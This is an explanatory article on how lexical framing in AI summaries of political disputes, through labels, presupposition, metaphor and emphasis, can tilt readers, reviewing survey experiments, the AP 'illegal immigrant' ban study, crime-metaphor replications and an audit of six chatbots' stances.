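# How Word Choice in AI Summaries of Contested Issues Influences Readers

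## What a summary can change without taking a side

An AI summary is a language model's short version of an article, a set of search results or a public debate. Companies now build such summaries into search engines, news sites and chat assistants. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey of nine countries, an average of 20% of respondents had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. A summary of a political dispute can influence readers by telling them which side is right. It can also influence them without expressing an opinion, through lexical framing, which means using word choice to guide how readers interpret facts.

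### Two summaries of one town

An invented case makes this easier to see. In a town, reported thefts rose from 500 to 560 in a year. A youth programme had closed the year before. The council will vote on hiring ten police officers. An assistant that has a long local article on all this could condense it as follows:

> Summary A: Criminals are preying on the town. Reported thefts rose from 500 to 560 in a year, and the council will vote on hiring ten officers.

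Or it could produce this:

> Summary B: Offending has spread in the town since its youth programme closed. Reported thefts rose from 500 to 560 in a year, and the council will vote on hiring ten officers.

After the colon the two are identical. The differences are all in the opening words:

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "criminals", a name for the people who steal | "offending", a name for what they do |
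| Metaphor | "preying": thieves as predators | "spread": theft as something like an illness |
| Cause in the foreground | the people who steal | the closing of the youth programme |

Neither sentence contains a view on whether the council should hire anyone. But hiring ten officers seems a more obvious response to predators than to the loss of a youth programme. This is only an interpretation. Finding out whether wording in AI summaries influences actual readers takes experiments, such as one at Yale.

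Stance is the position a text expresses for or against something, and neither summary has one on the hiring of officers. Slant is a measurable tilt in a text's wording or emphasis towards one side of a dispute. Summaries A and B plausibly slant in opposite directions, since supporters of the hiring would probably rather people read A and opponents would probably rather they read B. A text can also have a stance and very little slant. For example, the sentence "The council should hire ten officers; reported thefts rose from 500 to 560, and a youth programme closed the year before" takes a side but describes the facts in words that an opponent could accept.

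### How wording tilts a text

A single word can tilt a summary through its connotation, which is the approval, disapproval or associations it carries beyond what it refers to. "Criminals" and "people who stole something last year" may refer to the same people, but "criminals" suggests that crime is a lasting part of who they are, and many readers would hesitate to apply it to a fifteen-year-old who stole a bicycle.

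Presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted without asserting it, is less visible because it works through grammar. Suppose Summary A ended with "the council will vote on hiring ten officers to stop the crime wave". The sentence asserts that there will be a vote, but it presupposes that there is a crime wave. The presupposition remains even when the sentence is negated, as in "the council will not vote on hiring ten officers to stop the crime wave". Yet whether 60 more reported thefts amount to a wave may be what the two sides in the town want to argue about.

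*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes two ways of framing a whole set of facts. The first, equivalence framing, describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent words, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group faced the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option.

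Survey researchers have found the same thing with simpler wording. In the mid-1970s, 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman counts such cases as equivalence framing only if the wordings are equivalent. In the town, "up by 60 from 500" and "up 12% from 500" are equivalent. If the summarizer drops the 500, they no longer are, because a reader who learns only of a 12% rise cannot tell this town from a village where thefts went from 25 to 28. There is also less evidence on such figures than the fame of the disease experiment suggests. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman point out that almost none of the large political science literature on framing deals with equivalent descriptions of actual problems and their possible solutions.

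Emphasis framing makes some true considerations more prominent than others, so the versions differ in meaning. Summaries A and B are mostly examples of this. Americans tend to support more government spending on the poor when a question stresses that it helps poor people get ahead, and tend to oppose it when the question stresses higher taxes. Emphasis can also change people's reasons without changing their answers. In a study by Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders that Druckman describes, white Americans opposed affirmative action whether the researchers framed it as an undeserved advantage or as reverse discrimination. Racial attitudes strongly influenced their opinions under the first wording, while under the second their opinions depended on how much they thought the policy threatened their own group's interests. A poll that recorded only support and opposition would not have shown this difference.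 A reader of Summary B might likewise still support the ten officers but come to think of them as a stopgap.

### Selection and salience

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman gave the account of framing that best fits summaries. He wrote that framing "essentially involves selection and salience". A writer selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more salient in the text, in a way that promotes a certain definition of the problem, a cause, a moral evaluation or a remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news about foreign affairs. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, treated the rebels' conduct as atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A frame need not include all four elements, and many sentences include none. The first six words of Summary A present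 predation as the problem and criminals as its cause, and the verb "preying" contains the moral judgement. The remedy appears later, in the council's vote.

Entman uses "salience" to mean how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. Writers can increase it by placing the information prominently, repeating it, or tying it to symbols readers already know.

A summarizer cannot avoid selecting what to emphasize. If one of the local article's forty sentences concerns the youth programme, that programme has a fortieth of the text. In Summary B, "since its youth programme closed" takes up five of the thirty words, so the programme's share rises to a sixth. In Summary A, its share is zero. A thirty-word summary could not keep the share at a fortieth, which would be less than one word. The person or model writing it therefore has to give some details more weight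 than they had in the article and leave others out. Entman thought that leaving out a possible explanation or remedy may guide an audience as much as including one.

Salience is just as hard to avoid, since every sentence has to start somewhere and needs a subject and a verb. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of the experimental literature, concludes that framing is unavoidable in communication because every message must take one form and not another. It also argues that people who respond to a frame are mostly responding sensibly to messages that convey different information.

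A summary could simply list the facts: "Reported thefts rose from 500 to 560 in a year, a youth programme closed the year before, and the council will vote on hiring ten officers." This is milder than A or B, and better for most purposes. But many other things presumably happened in the town in the year before the rise, and a reader who sees only the programme's closure mentioned will assume it was included for a reason. Framing is unavoidable, but some wordings are more slanted than others, and which of them deserves to be called neutral depends on the standard used.

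Comparing A with B does not reveal a further kind of selection, because both leave out the same options. Entman describes American coverage before the 1991 Gulf War, which presented a choice between war soon and sanctions with war probably later. Journalists reported facts and evaluations on either side of that choice but hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. The town's summaries omit options in the same way on a small scale. They differ over the cause of the thefts, but both mention only the remedy on the council's agenda. Neither would prompt a reader to ask whether the council could reopen the youth programme.

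None of this guarantees an effect. Entman treats salience as depending on both the text and the ideas readers already hold. Someone who used to run a youth club may think of the programme even though Summary A omits it, and someone whose shop has been burgled twice may overlook it in Summary B.

### What a stance audit records

In a stance test, a coder decides whether a text supports or opposes a given proposition. The coder is increasingly an LLM judge, a language model that rates or classifies texts in place of a person. For the proposition "the council should hire ten officers", a coder would most likely, and correctly, mark both Summary A and Summary B as neutral, but that doesn't make the two summaries interchangeable.

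Entman complained that coders studying newspapers often add up the positive and negative statements in a text as if all of them counted equally, and so misjudge what most readers take away. He also argued that reporters can follow every rule of objectivity and still convey one dominant frame, because a few opposing facts scattered through a story do not amount to a second interpretation that an inattentive reader would notice.

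*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six models, led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and carried out before the country's September 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 policy propositions, most of them from Swedish online voter guides, with 77 writing tasks such as essays, policy briefs and social media posts. They gave the models each combination in three wordings, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea, and collected 148,302 responses. An LLM judge sorted the responses into "only pro", "mostly pro", "neutral/ambivalent", "mostly con", "only con" and refusals. The university's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), describes the texts as sorted into neutral, positive and negative, but the paper uses those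 three words for the prompts.

To get a model's position on an issue, the researchers scored these labels from +2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con", left out refusals and took the average. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for instance, Grok produced 11 texts that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con. Its average was therefore (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or about −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83.

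In the audit, OpenAI's GPT responded to neutral prompts with mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok gave mostly one-sided support on 50 and differed from the other models on several questions about migration, crime and gender. When a prompt called for one side, the models largely followed it. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant for any model. The stance labels call for some caution because human coders have not yet finished checking a sample of 540 of them.

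Bruinsma and colleagues list framing as a separate route of influence. In their example, which is close to the town's dispute, a text in favour of stricter penalties may stress victims, public order, state authority or inequality. All four versions could get the same label. The "neutral/ambivalent" category covers anything descriptive or roughly balanced, so Summaries A and B would probably both fall into it. GPT has the best claim to neutrality in the audit, but it is also the model for which the audit leaves the most texts whose slant nobody has examined. The tasks include "write me a summary on X", but the summaries can't be compared with a source because the models worked from a bare proposition, without an article whose emphasis they could have kept or changed.

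The test's own wording may have affected its results. The paper's English example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which assumes that it should. No model opposed any neutrally worded proposition more than half the time, and the researchers acknowledge that the phrasing and choice of propositions may be part of the reason.

### Slant, error and open persuasion

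Slant also differs from factual error and from open persuasion. If an assistant wrote that thefts had risen to 650, anyone with the article could point to the mistake, and correcting the number would fix it. Summary A has no wrong number to correct. A writer who argues that the council should hire ten officers has declared a side, so a reader who disagrees knows to argue back or discount what follows. Summary A comes with no such warning, and people who want an article condensed have little reason to look for signs of slant.

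The line between a change in wording and an error is not always clear. In Summary B, "since its youth programme closed" can mean "after it closed", which the article supports, or "because it closed", which it doesn't establish. A fact-checker might approve the sentence based on the first meaning, but readers could still take the second.

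## Labels for people, policies and events

A label is the name a text gives to a person, group, policy or event. Much of the connotation of a label such as "criminals" is what the American philosopher Charles Stevenson called emotive meaning, a word's power to express or arouse attitudes, which comes from a history of use in emotional situations. Bertrand Russell made a similar point as a joke on BBC radio in 1948, when he conjugated an irregular verb: "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool." All three phrases describe someone who refuses to change their mind. This pattern is called emotive conjugation, and it can help check a summary for bias. If a summary calls one party's refusal to compromise "principled" and the other's "stubborn", the writer should be able to point to a difference in what the parties did.

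In Russell's joke, the description stays the same and only the attitude changes. Many rival political labels also differ in what they presuppose or strictly mean. When they do, a summarizer who swaps one for the other changes the information as well as the tone.

### Immigration, tax and terrorism

"Illegal immigrant" and "undocumented migrant" refer, for most purposes, to the same people, those who live in a country without legal permission. Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013), in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, collected Americans' arguments for each term. The conservative *Washington Times* defended "illegal" as specific and accurate, and complained that "undocumented immigrant" "purposefully removes a stigma that should rightly remain". A *New York Times* columnist objected that "illegal" spreads like a stain from the offence to the whole person. The newspaper and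 the columnist both think "illegal" carries a stigma, but they disagree about whether the people deserve it.

The literal meanings of "illegal" and "undocumented" don't settle which word to use. The researchers Frank Bean and Lindsay Lowell, whom Merolla and colleagues quote, pointed out that many "undocumented" migrants do have documents, usually counterfeit ones. They also objected to "illegal" because American employers could lawfully hire such workers until 1986 and the government has not systematically enforced the ban since, but this argument is weaker because it has more to do with employers than with immigrants. Bean and Lowell preferred "unauthorized", as do many federal agencies. An immigrant has come to settle, while a migrant may return home, so a summarizer who turns "illegal immigrants" into "undocumented migrants" changes the meaning of the noun as well as the adjective. Some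 people fit neither "illegal" nor "undocumented" well, such as someone who crossed a border without permission, applied for asylum and now has government papers while waiting for a decision.

Republicans call the American tax on the property of the dead the "death tax" and Democrats call it the "estate tax", as the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) notes. Both names are accurate, since one gives the occasion for the tax and the other gives the thing taxed, but they suggest different things about who pays. Everybody dies, so a reader who has never heard of the exemption ($15 million per person in 2026) could easily conclude from "death tax" that everybody's heirs will pay. "Estate" makes many people think of a large house with grounds, which is a better guide to who pays but also makes the tax easier to defend. A summary has a decent reason to prefer "estate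 tax", because the statute uses that name, but mentioning the exemption would probably help the reader more than either name. Using "inheritance tax" as a compromise would be a mistake, because that is a different tax, which heirs pay on what they receive and which only a few American states have.

On most definitions, a "terrorist" uses violence against civilians to frighten a population or a government for political ends, which "militant" does not imply. Hamas, which Britain had already banned as a terrorist organization, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians. British ministers criticized the BBC for calling the attackers "militants". The BBC's John Simpson answered that "terrorist" is a loaded word people use about groups they morally disapprove of, and that the BBC would report others' use of it without adopting it. The ministers were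 relying on the word's descriptive meaning, which the deliberate killing of civilians satisfies on nearly any definition. Simpson was objecting to its emotive meaning, because a broadcaster that uses the word joins in the condemnation.

"Hamas is a terrorist organization" asserts the label, while "The terrorists crossed the border at dawn" presupposes it. Short summaries tend to use the second form because a noun takes less room than explaining who has designated whom. "Hamas, which Britain lists as a terrorist organization" is a few words longer, but it is true whatever the reader thinks of the listing. For some disputes, though, no available wording is acceptable to both sides.

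### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

How much do such choices matter to readers? The largest effect on record comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey by NORC at the University of Chicago. Since 1973 it has asked Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. Smith (2006) describes the wording experiments that the survey added in 1984, when it gave three versions of its eleven items to random thirds of the respondents. Some people heard "welfare" and others heard "assistance to the poor". Because chance decides who hears which, the wording is the only systematic difference between the groups. AP-NORC (2020) gives these figures for 2014:

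| Spending on | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| "assistance to the poor" | 62% | 24% | 12% |
| "welfare" | 19% | 29% | 49% |

The 43-point gap in the first column is nearly twice the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" in the old question about Communist speakers. But "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" probably don't mean the same thing. To many Americans "welfare" means cash payments to families without work, while "assistance to the poor" can include food aid, medical care, housing and job training. Someone could consistently want more assistance to the poor and less welfare.

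Survey researchers have also suggested that "welfare" makes people think of waste and undeserving recipients. Opinions depend on who the recipients are. *Government Welfare poll results* (2024) reports a survey that asked American adult citizens how much help various groups receive, with the help randomly called either "welfare" or "assistance". Across both wordings, 11% thought that poor people get too much, compared with 28% for convicted felons and 45% for immigrants. A label that changes which of these groups a reader pictures could therefore change the reader's answer considerably.

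A summary that describes a cut in food aid and medical cover as "welfare cuts" therefore risks changing a reader's judgement in a single reading. The writer can easily avoid this by naming the programmes. The effect would probably be smaller than 43 points, because the survey item contains little apart from the label, whereas a summary normally also specifies which benefits and how much money are at stake. The experiment is less informative about the effect of using a label everywhere. It measures associations that "welfare" had already acquired over decades of political argument, and it can't show how much one more source using the word would strengthen them.

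### Changing one word in an immigration question

Merolla and colleagues tested labels that come closer to naming the same people. In a national online survey in November 2007, they asked 2,188 respondents three questions about immigration policy, randomly varying whether they called the immigrants "illegal", "undocumented" or "unauthorized". They also varied the description of each policy. For instance, one group rated how far it agreed that such immigrants should be given "amnesty" if the country could seal its borders and enforce its immigration laws. Another group read "the opportunity to eventually become legal citizens" instead of "amnesty".

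The labels for people made no detectable difference on any of the three policies. On legalization, respondents who read "illegal" were even slightly less opposed than the others, though the difference was well within chance. The policy wording did matter. The researchers scored answers from −2, strongly restrictive, to +2, strongly permissive:

| Policy | Wordings compared | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
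| Legalization | "amnesty" or "the opportunity to eventually become legal citizens" | 0.51 |
| Legal status for students and recruits | with or without "who came to the U.S. as young children" | 0.26 |
| Citizenship for children born in the country | under "the Constitution" or under "current law" | 0.15 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On the second policy, the extra phrase raised average support from 0.07 to 0.41.

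Immigrant respondents were about 10 percentage points more likely to take the most permissive position on legal status for students and recruits when they read "illegal" than when they read "undocumented", contrary to what campaigners on both sides would expect. They seem to have reacted against the label. The evidence is weak, however, because the result was not significant at the usual 5% level and was one of only two such patterns among the five personal characteristics the researchers checked.

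Merolla and colleagues suggest that the labels for people had little effect because Americans already had a concrete picture of an "illegal immigrant" and knew much less about the policies. "Undocumented" may also have been too unfamiliar to bring anything milder to mind. In 5,851 newspaper and cable news stories from 2007 to 2011 about people without legal status, 96% used "illegal" and 3% used "undocumented". But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because "amnesty" had the strongest effect in the experiment and was familiar too. It appeared in 47% of the stories about legalization, compared with 27% for "path to citizenship".

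A simpler reason is that "amnesty" and "the opportunity to eventually become legal citizens" differ in meaning. An amnesty forgives an offence, possibly without conditions, and need not make anybody a citizen, while the other phrase leaves room for conditions and a long wait. The labels for people added almost no information, because a question about whether immigrants should be able to "earn legal status" already implies that they lack it. Most summaries of an immigration bill imply this too. This study therefore gives little reason to expect that swapping "illegal" for "undocumented" in a single summary, with the rest kept the same, would change readers' policy views. Calling the bill an "amnesty" is more cause for concern.

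### The Associated Press ban

A survey question exposes people to a label once, but readers encounter the house style of the Associated Press (AP) day after day, because newspapers and broadcasters across the United States often run its articles with few changes. In April 2013, AP abruptly stopped using "illegal immigrant", a term it had recommended until then. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, used this decision to estimate how a change of vocabulary affects opinion.

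Djourelova compared places by how much of their newspapers' immigration coverage had come from the AP before the ban. Comparing only the years before and after the ban would not have isolated its effect, because much else happened in American immigration politics in 2013. If one county's main paper takes most of its immigration stories from the AP and another county's paper writes its own, national events should affect both counties, but the ban should change the wording mainly in the first. If opinion then shifts more in the first county, the ban is a plausible cause. This inference relies on the assumption that without the ban, opinion in the two kinds of county would have moved in parallel.

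Newspapers often fail to credit the AP, so Djourelova measured this reliance by comparing text. She counted an article as copied if more than half of its opening text matched an AP dispatch from the day before (*Online Appendix*, Djourelova, 2023). Even among articles whose openings were almost identical to a dispatch, no more than 60% credited the agency.

Across 2,385 print and online outlets, those above the median in reliance on the AP reduced their use of "illegal immigrant" by about 7 percentage points more than the rest, measured as a share of their articles mentioning immigrants. An earlier version, *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2020), puts the relative fall in AP-reliant outlets at 28%. At daily newspapers, the decline linked to AP reliance was almost entirely in articles taken from the AP, with no clear change in the papers' own reporting. Editors mostly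 seem to have passed on the new wording without adopting it, much as an AI model may pass on the labels in a user's question.

Opinion also moved, but by much less. Djourelova linked the newspapers to about 192,000 respondents in a large annual election survey. After the ban, support for increasing border security, which 55% of respondents favoured, was 0.8 percentage points lower in a county with AP reliance one standard deviation higher. The American Economic Association puts this at roughly 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Support also fell for fining firms that employ people who are in the country illegally, and for letting police question those they suspect of it. The shift was stronger among moderates and in places with few immigrants. Djourelova found no effect on votes.

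Several checks support Djourelova's interpretation. Before the ban, opinion in AP-reliant counties was not diverging from opinion elsewhere. Reliance on Reuters, a rival agency that had not yet changed its wording, showed no similar effect, and views on abortion, gay marriage and health care didn't change. The survey kept using "illegal immigrants" in its questions, so a change in question wording can't explain the result. AP dispatches also didn't become friendlier to immigrants in other ways. Apart from the banned term and its substitutes, neither their tone nor their share of phrases typical of one party changed with the ban.

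One of her estimates looks surprisingly large for a two-word term, though. If AP reliance affected opinion only through this term, then each drop of 10 percentage points in the share of immigrant coverage using it lowered support for border security by about 4.5 points. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In the same data, ordinary changes over time in how often a county's papers used the term had no visible relation to opinion. That may be because such changes are noisy, or because newspapers respond to their readers' opinions as well as influencing them.

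The 0.8 points could also be too low. The study measures what circulated in a county, and many residents never read a newspaper. *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes* (Firsin, 2026) finds that attitudes also softened in areas with many Facebook ties to the places most affected. If so, the ban also affected some of Djourelova's comparison counties, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

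### Why the results differ

The two immigration studies conflict less than they seem to. The shift Djourelova reports, 0.8 points on a yes-or-no question, is less than a fiftieth of a standard deviation. With about 730 people reading each label, Merolla and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 standard deviations or more, so they could not have detected an effect that small. Their result rules out a large effect of reading the word once, but not a small one.

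The studies also compared different things. When the AP gave up "illegal immigrant", it had approved substitutes such as "living in the country illegally", but mostly its writers just left legal status out. Many readers who would have seen "illegal immigrants" now saw "immigrants", a word that covers millions of people with every right to be there. Djourelova's appendix gathers the earlier survey experiments on immigration labels, and they suggest how much this matters. The last column gives the change in restrictive or negative views under the first wording, as a percentage of the average under the second:

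| First wording | Second wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "undocumented immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" | none in two studies, −8.1% and −9.1% in two others |
| "undocumented workers" | "illegal aliens" | −10.6% |
| "illegal" or "undocumented immigrant" | "illegal alien" | +12.7% |
| "Latino immigrants" | "undocumented Latino immigrants" | −6.3% |
| "opportunity to become citizen" | "amnesty" | −17.8% |
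| "immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" | −29.1% |

When the labels refer to the same people, the results vary around a modest effect, and one is in the opposite direction from the one expected. The two largest changes come from wordings that differ in meaning. The "Latino immigrants" row is an exception, because its wording changes the meaning but barely changes opinion. The overall pattern still fits the "welfare" experiment, where the phrases probably don't refer to the same spending.

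This makes it less clear that repetition caused the effect in the AP study. The −29.1% comes from an experiment in which people read the words in a single sitting, so dropping legal status can affect answers without months of exposure. There is some evidence that repetition matters. In the 2020 version of the paper, Djourelova attributes the effect to frequent readers, and the appendix shows no clear shift in the 2013 survey, from the year of the ban, but a marked one in 2014. Still, the AP's readers saw the new wording repeatedly, and it also differed in meaning from the old wording. No study here separates the effects of repetition and meaning.

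Wording also has more influence on people who know less about an issue, and they are the most likely to want a summary. The phrase about young children made Republicans 13 percentage points less likely to take the most restrictive position, but Democrats only 2.5 points less likely. Merolla and colleagues think this is because conservative news outlets had rarely presented that argument to their audiences. Djourelova found stronger effects among moderates and in places with few immigrants, which fits the same explanation.

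For a summary read once, the labels to worry about are those that change the meaning, and a checker can find them by comparing the summary with its source. Differences in connotation alone matter more when everybody reads the same vocabulary. An AI model that consistently uses one label is in a position like the AP's, because the label appears in summaries for readers who didn't choose it and may not notice it. Even then, the AP study suggests a shift of about a point in policy views and none in votes. Developers who want to avoid "illegal immigrant" should also check what replaces it. If a story is about deporting people without legal status, a summary that calls them only "immigrants" leaves out the central fact, and a reader who favours the deportations could fairly call that slant.

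## Metaphors for social problems

Unlike a label, a metaphor describes a thing as if it were something else, and so can suggest what to do about it. Before their experiments on crime, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 28 people how to deal with two literal emergencies. If a wild beast was preying on a city, people wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If a virus was infecting a city, they wanted to find its source, stop it spreading and teach residents better hygiene. Readers might carry these ideas over to crime, favouring more police and longer sentences if it is called a beast, or better schools and more jobs if it is called a virus. They need not draw either conclusion, since people also talk of fighting a virus, and a quarantine is a strict form of enforcement.

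The idea behind such experiments comes from *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), in which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people think in metaphors as well as speak in them. Their conceptual metaphor theory holds that people understand an abstract subject by borrowing structure from a more familiar one. For example, "She shot down all my arguments" is a sign that the speaker thinks of argument as war. *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, a study of vaccine metaphors, explains that someone who thinks of argument this way will see winning as the goal. The crime experiments test only the theory's claim that a different metaphor in a text leads readers to different conclusions, so even a large effect wouldn't prove that people ordinarily understand crime by thinking of beasts or viruses.

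### Crime in Addison

In the first experiment, 485 students at Stanford and the University of California, Merced, read a paragraph about crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other half that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement and social reform. Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who read about a beast and 56% from those who read about a virus.

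The other four experiments used paid online participants in the United States. In the second, the versions differed by a single word, describing crime as either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging Addison. In the third, participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. In the last two, participants chose one of four subjects to investigate (schools and youth programmes, the economy, the police or the prisons), and the metaphor appeared in either the first or the last sentence.

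| Experiment | Answers counted | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Several metaphorical words | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2. One word, first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 3. Synonym task only | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 4. One word, first sentence, choice of subject | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 5. One word, last sentence, choice of subject | 172 | 31% | 36% |

The third result suggests that the word has to describe crime to have an effect, and that merely thinking of beasts is not enough. From the fifth, Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what comes after it. For example, the report mentioned that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which can bring to mind either a broken fence or a poor immune system. If they are right, a metaphor matters most in the opening sentence of a summary, where "preying" appears in the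 town's Summary A. But their conclusion depends on comparing two online samples of fewer than 200 people each.

In the first experiment, only 3% of participants named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report. Most chose the statistics, which were the same for everyone. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports a second set of experiments, in which the effect appeared even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

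### A failed replication and a reply

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) pointed out two problems with the design. Without a version that used neither metaphor, nobody could tell whether "beast" had pushed people towards enforcement or "virus" had pushed them away from it. The report also contained other metaphors, such as "succumbed to", which might have contributed to the effect. They added a third opening, "Crime is a problem", and wrote a version of each text without the supporting metaphors. Participants ranked five policies: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform, welfare and jobs, and neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Each participant's score, from 0 to 2, was the number of enforcement policies among their top two choices.

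The metaphors made no detectable difference in any of their four experiments. One was in Dutch, with 253 people, and three were in English, with 259, 252 and 1,026. In the fourth and largest, the average scores were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". The first three experiments could easily have missed a small effect, but the researchers made the fourth large enough to detect one.

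Reading about crime did change people's answers. In the second experiment the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, with similar increases whichever version people read. Some of this may be a sensible response to new facts, because the first question was about the top ten American cities and the second was about a city where crime had jumped. A summary that reports a rise in thefts in plain words may still make readers more likely to favour hiring police officers.

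Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the null result came from misclassifying one policy, neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), the programmes received an average rating of 59 from 35 people in 2011, but 37 from a new group of 242 people in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the policy as reform and reanalysed the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues, using the 350 people who had read the original text with one of the metaphors. "Beast" readers chose enforcement about 5 percentage points more often than "virus" readers, and a new experiment with 526 people produced a similar gap. Under the old classification, "beast" readers in the combined data had chosen enforcement less often than "virus" readers.

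The word "problem" may not be neutral. On average, people rated how severe it made crime sound at 58 out of 100, compared with about 79 for "beast" or "virus". Replacing a metaphor with a literal word can therefore also change how severe an issue sounds.

The reclassification is reasonable, but the researchers made it after seeing the null result, which leaves more room for finding an expected pattern by chance. Their last experiment avoids this problem by leaving out neighbourhood watch. They asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education reform, and 61.0% of "beast" readers chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of "virus" readers. They reported this as statistically significant because more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor. A more natural test compares the two groups directly, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

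*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* reports finding the effect again, so the evidence is mixed. Opposing metaphors for crime may change people's choice of policy by about five to eight points, or not at all. The original gap of 18 points is probably much too high. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky stressed that the metaphor mattered more than whether a participant was a Republican, but in their 2015 data party mattered more. They note in their defence that they changed only one word, while real writers extend and repeat their metaphors. A short summary has little room for that, but a model that uses the same metaphor in thousands of summaries would repeat it across them.

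### Metaphorical words and metaphorical concepts

Crime in one fictional city is a narrow basis for judging political metaphors in general. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined the results of 91 experiments from 2000 to 2017. It included only experiments that compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical version, so it covered those by Steen and colleagues but not the 2011 experiments.

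They distinguished two ways for a text to be metaphorical. It can use metaphorical words, such as "battle" and "attack" for a political disagreement. It can also rely on a metaphorical concept without using any such words. For example, a news story about who is ahead in the polls treats an election as a contest even if it never mentions a race.

| Kind of metaphor | Experiments | Participants | Cohen's d |
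|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 55 | 20,116 | 0.04 |
| Concepts | 36 | 14,667 | 0.22 |
| Both | 91 | 34,783 | 0.11 |

On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.04 is about 2 percentage points and an effect of 0.22 is about 11. The true effects may be smaller. Experiments in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for those in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, which suggests that some weak results were never published in journals.

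At least part of the 0.22 effect for concepts is emphasis framing, because a story about the polls and a story about the candidates' policies contain different information. The fivefold difference therefore doesn't show that concepts are more persuasive because they are more deeply metaphorical. The largest effects of labels also came from wordings that differed in meaning. For someone deciding whether a summary should call a budget dispute a "battle", 0.04 is the more relevant figure.

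Within this average, metaphorical words barely affected attitudes, such as support for a policy (0.03), but had a larger effect on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how great a threat is (0.27). Only 16 experiments measured beliefs, so the second figure is much less certain. Still, a reader of Summary A might keep the same view on hiring officers but come to think the town is more dangerous than it is. A survey that asked only about hiring officers would not detect that change.

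### Waves, floods, burdens and tax relief

Many people would write "crime wave" in a summary, though few would write "crime is a beast". Conventional metaphors like "crime wave" are so familiar that readers may take them as literal. They are also by far the most common kind. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 94 film reviews that contained a metaphor about every 23 words, and conventional metaphors outnumbered creative ones by roughly nine to one. Political news may differ, but a hundred-word summary could easily contain three or four metaphors.

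Conventional metaphors can still favour one side of a dispute. A "flood" or "wave" of migrants presents the country as a container and the migrants as water, which makes a barrier seem the obvious remedy. Calling people or taxes a "burden" presents them as a weight that somebody would be better off without, and omits what migrants contribute or what taxes pay for. Lakoff's best-known example is "tax relief", a phrase George W. Bush's administration often used. People get relief from an affliction, so the phrase presupposes that taxes are one, and opponents of the relief seem to want the suffering to continue. The effect must depend on the audience, though, because in Britain "tax relief" is also the official name for certain deductions, and many people there probably hear no metaphor in it.

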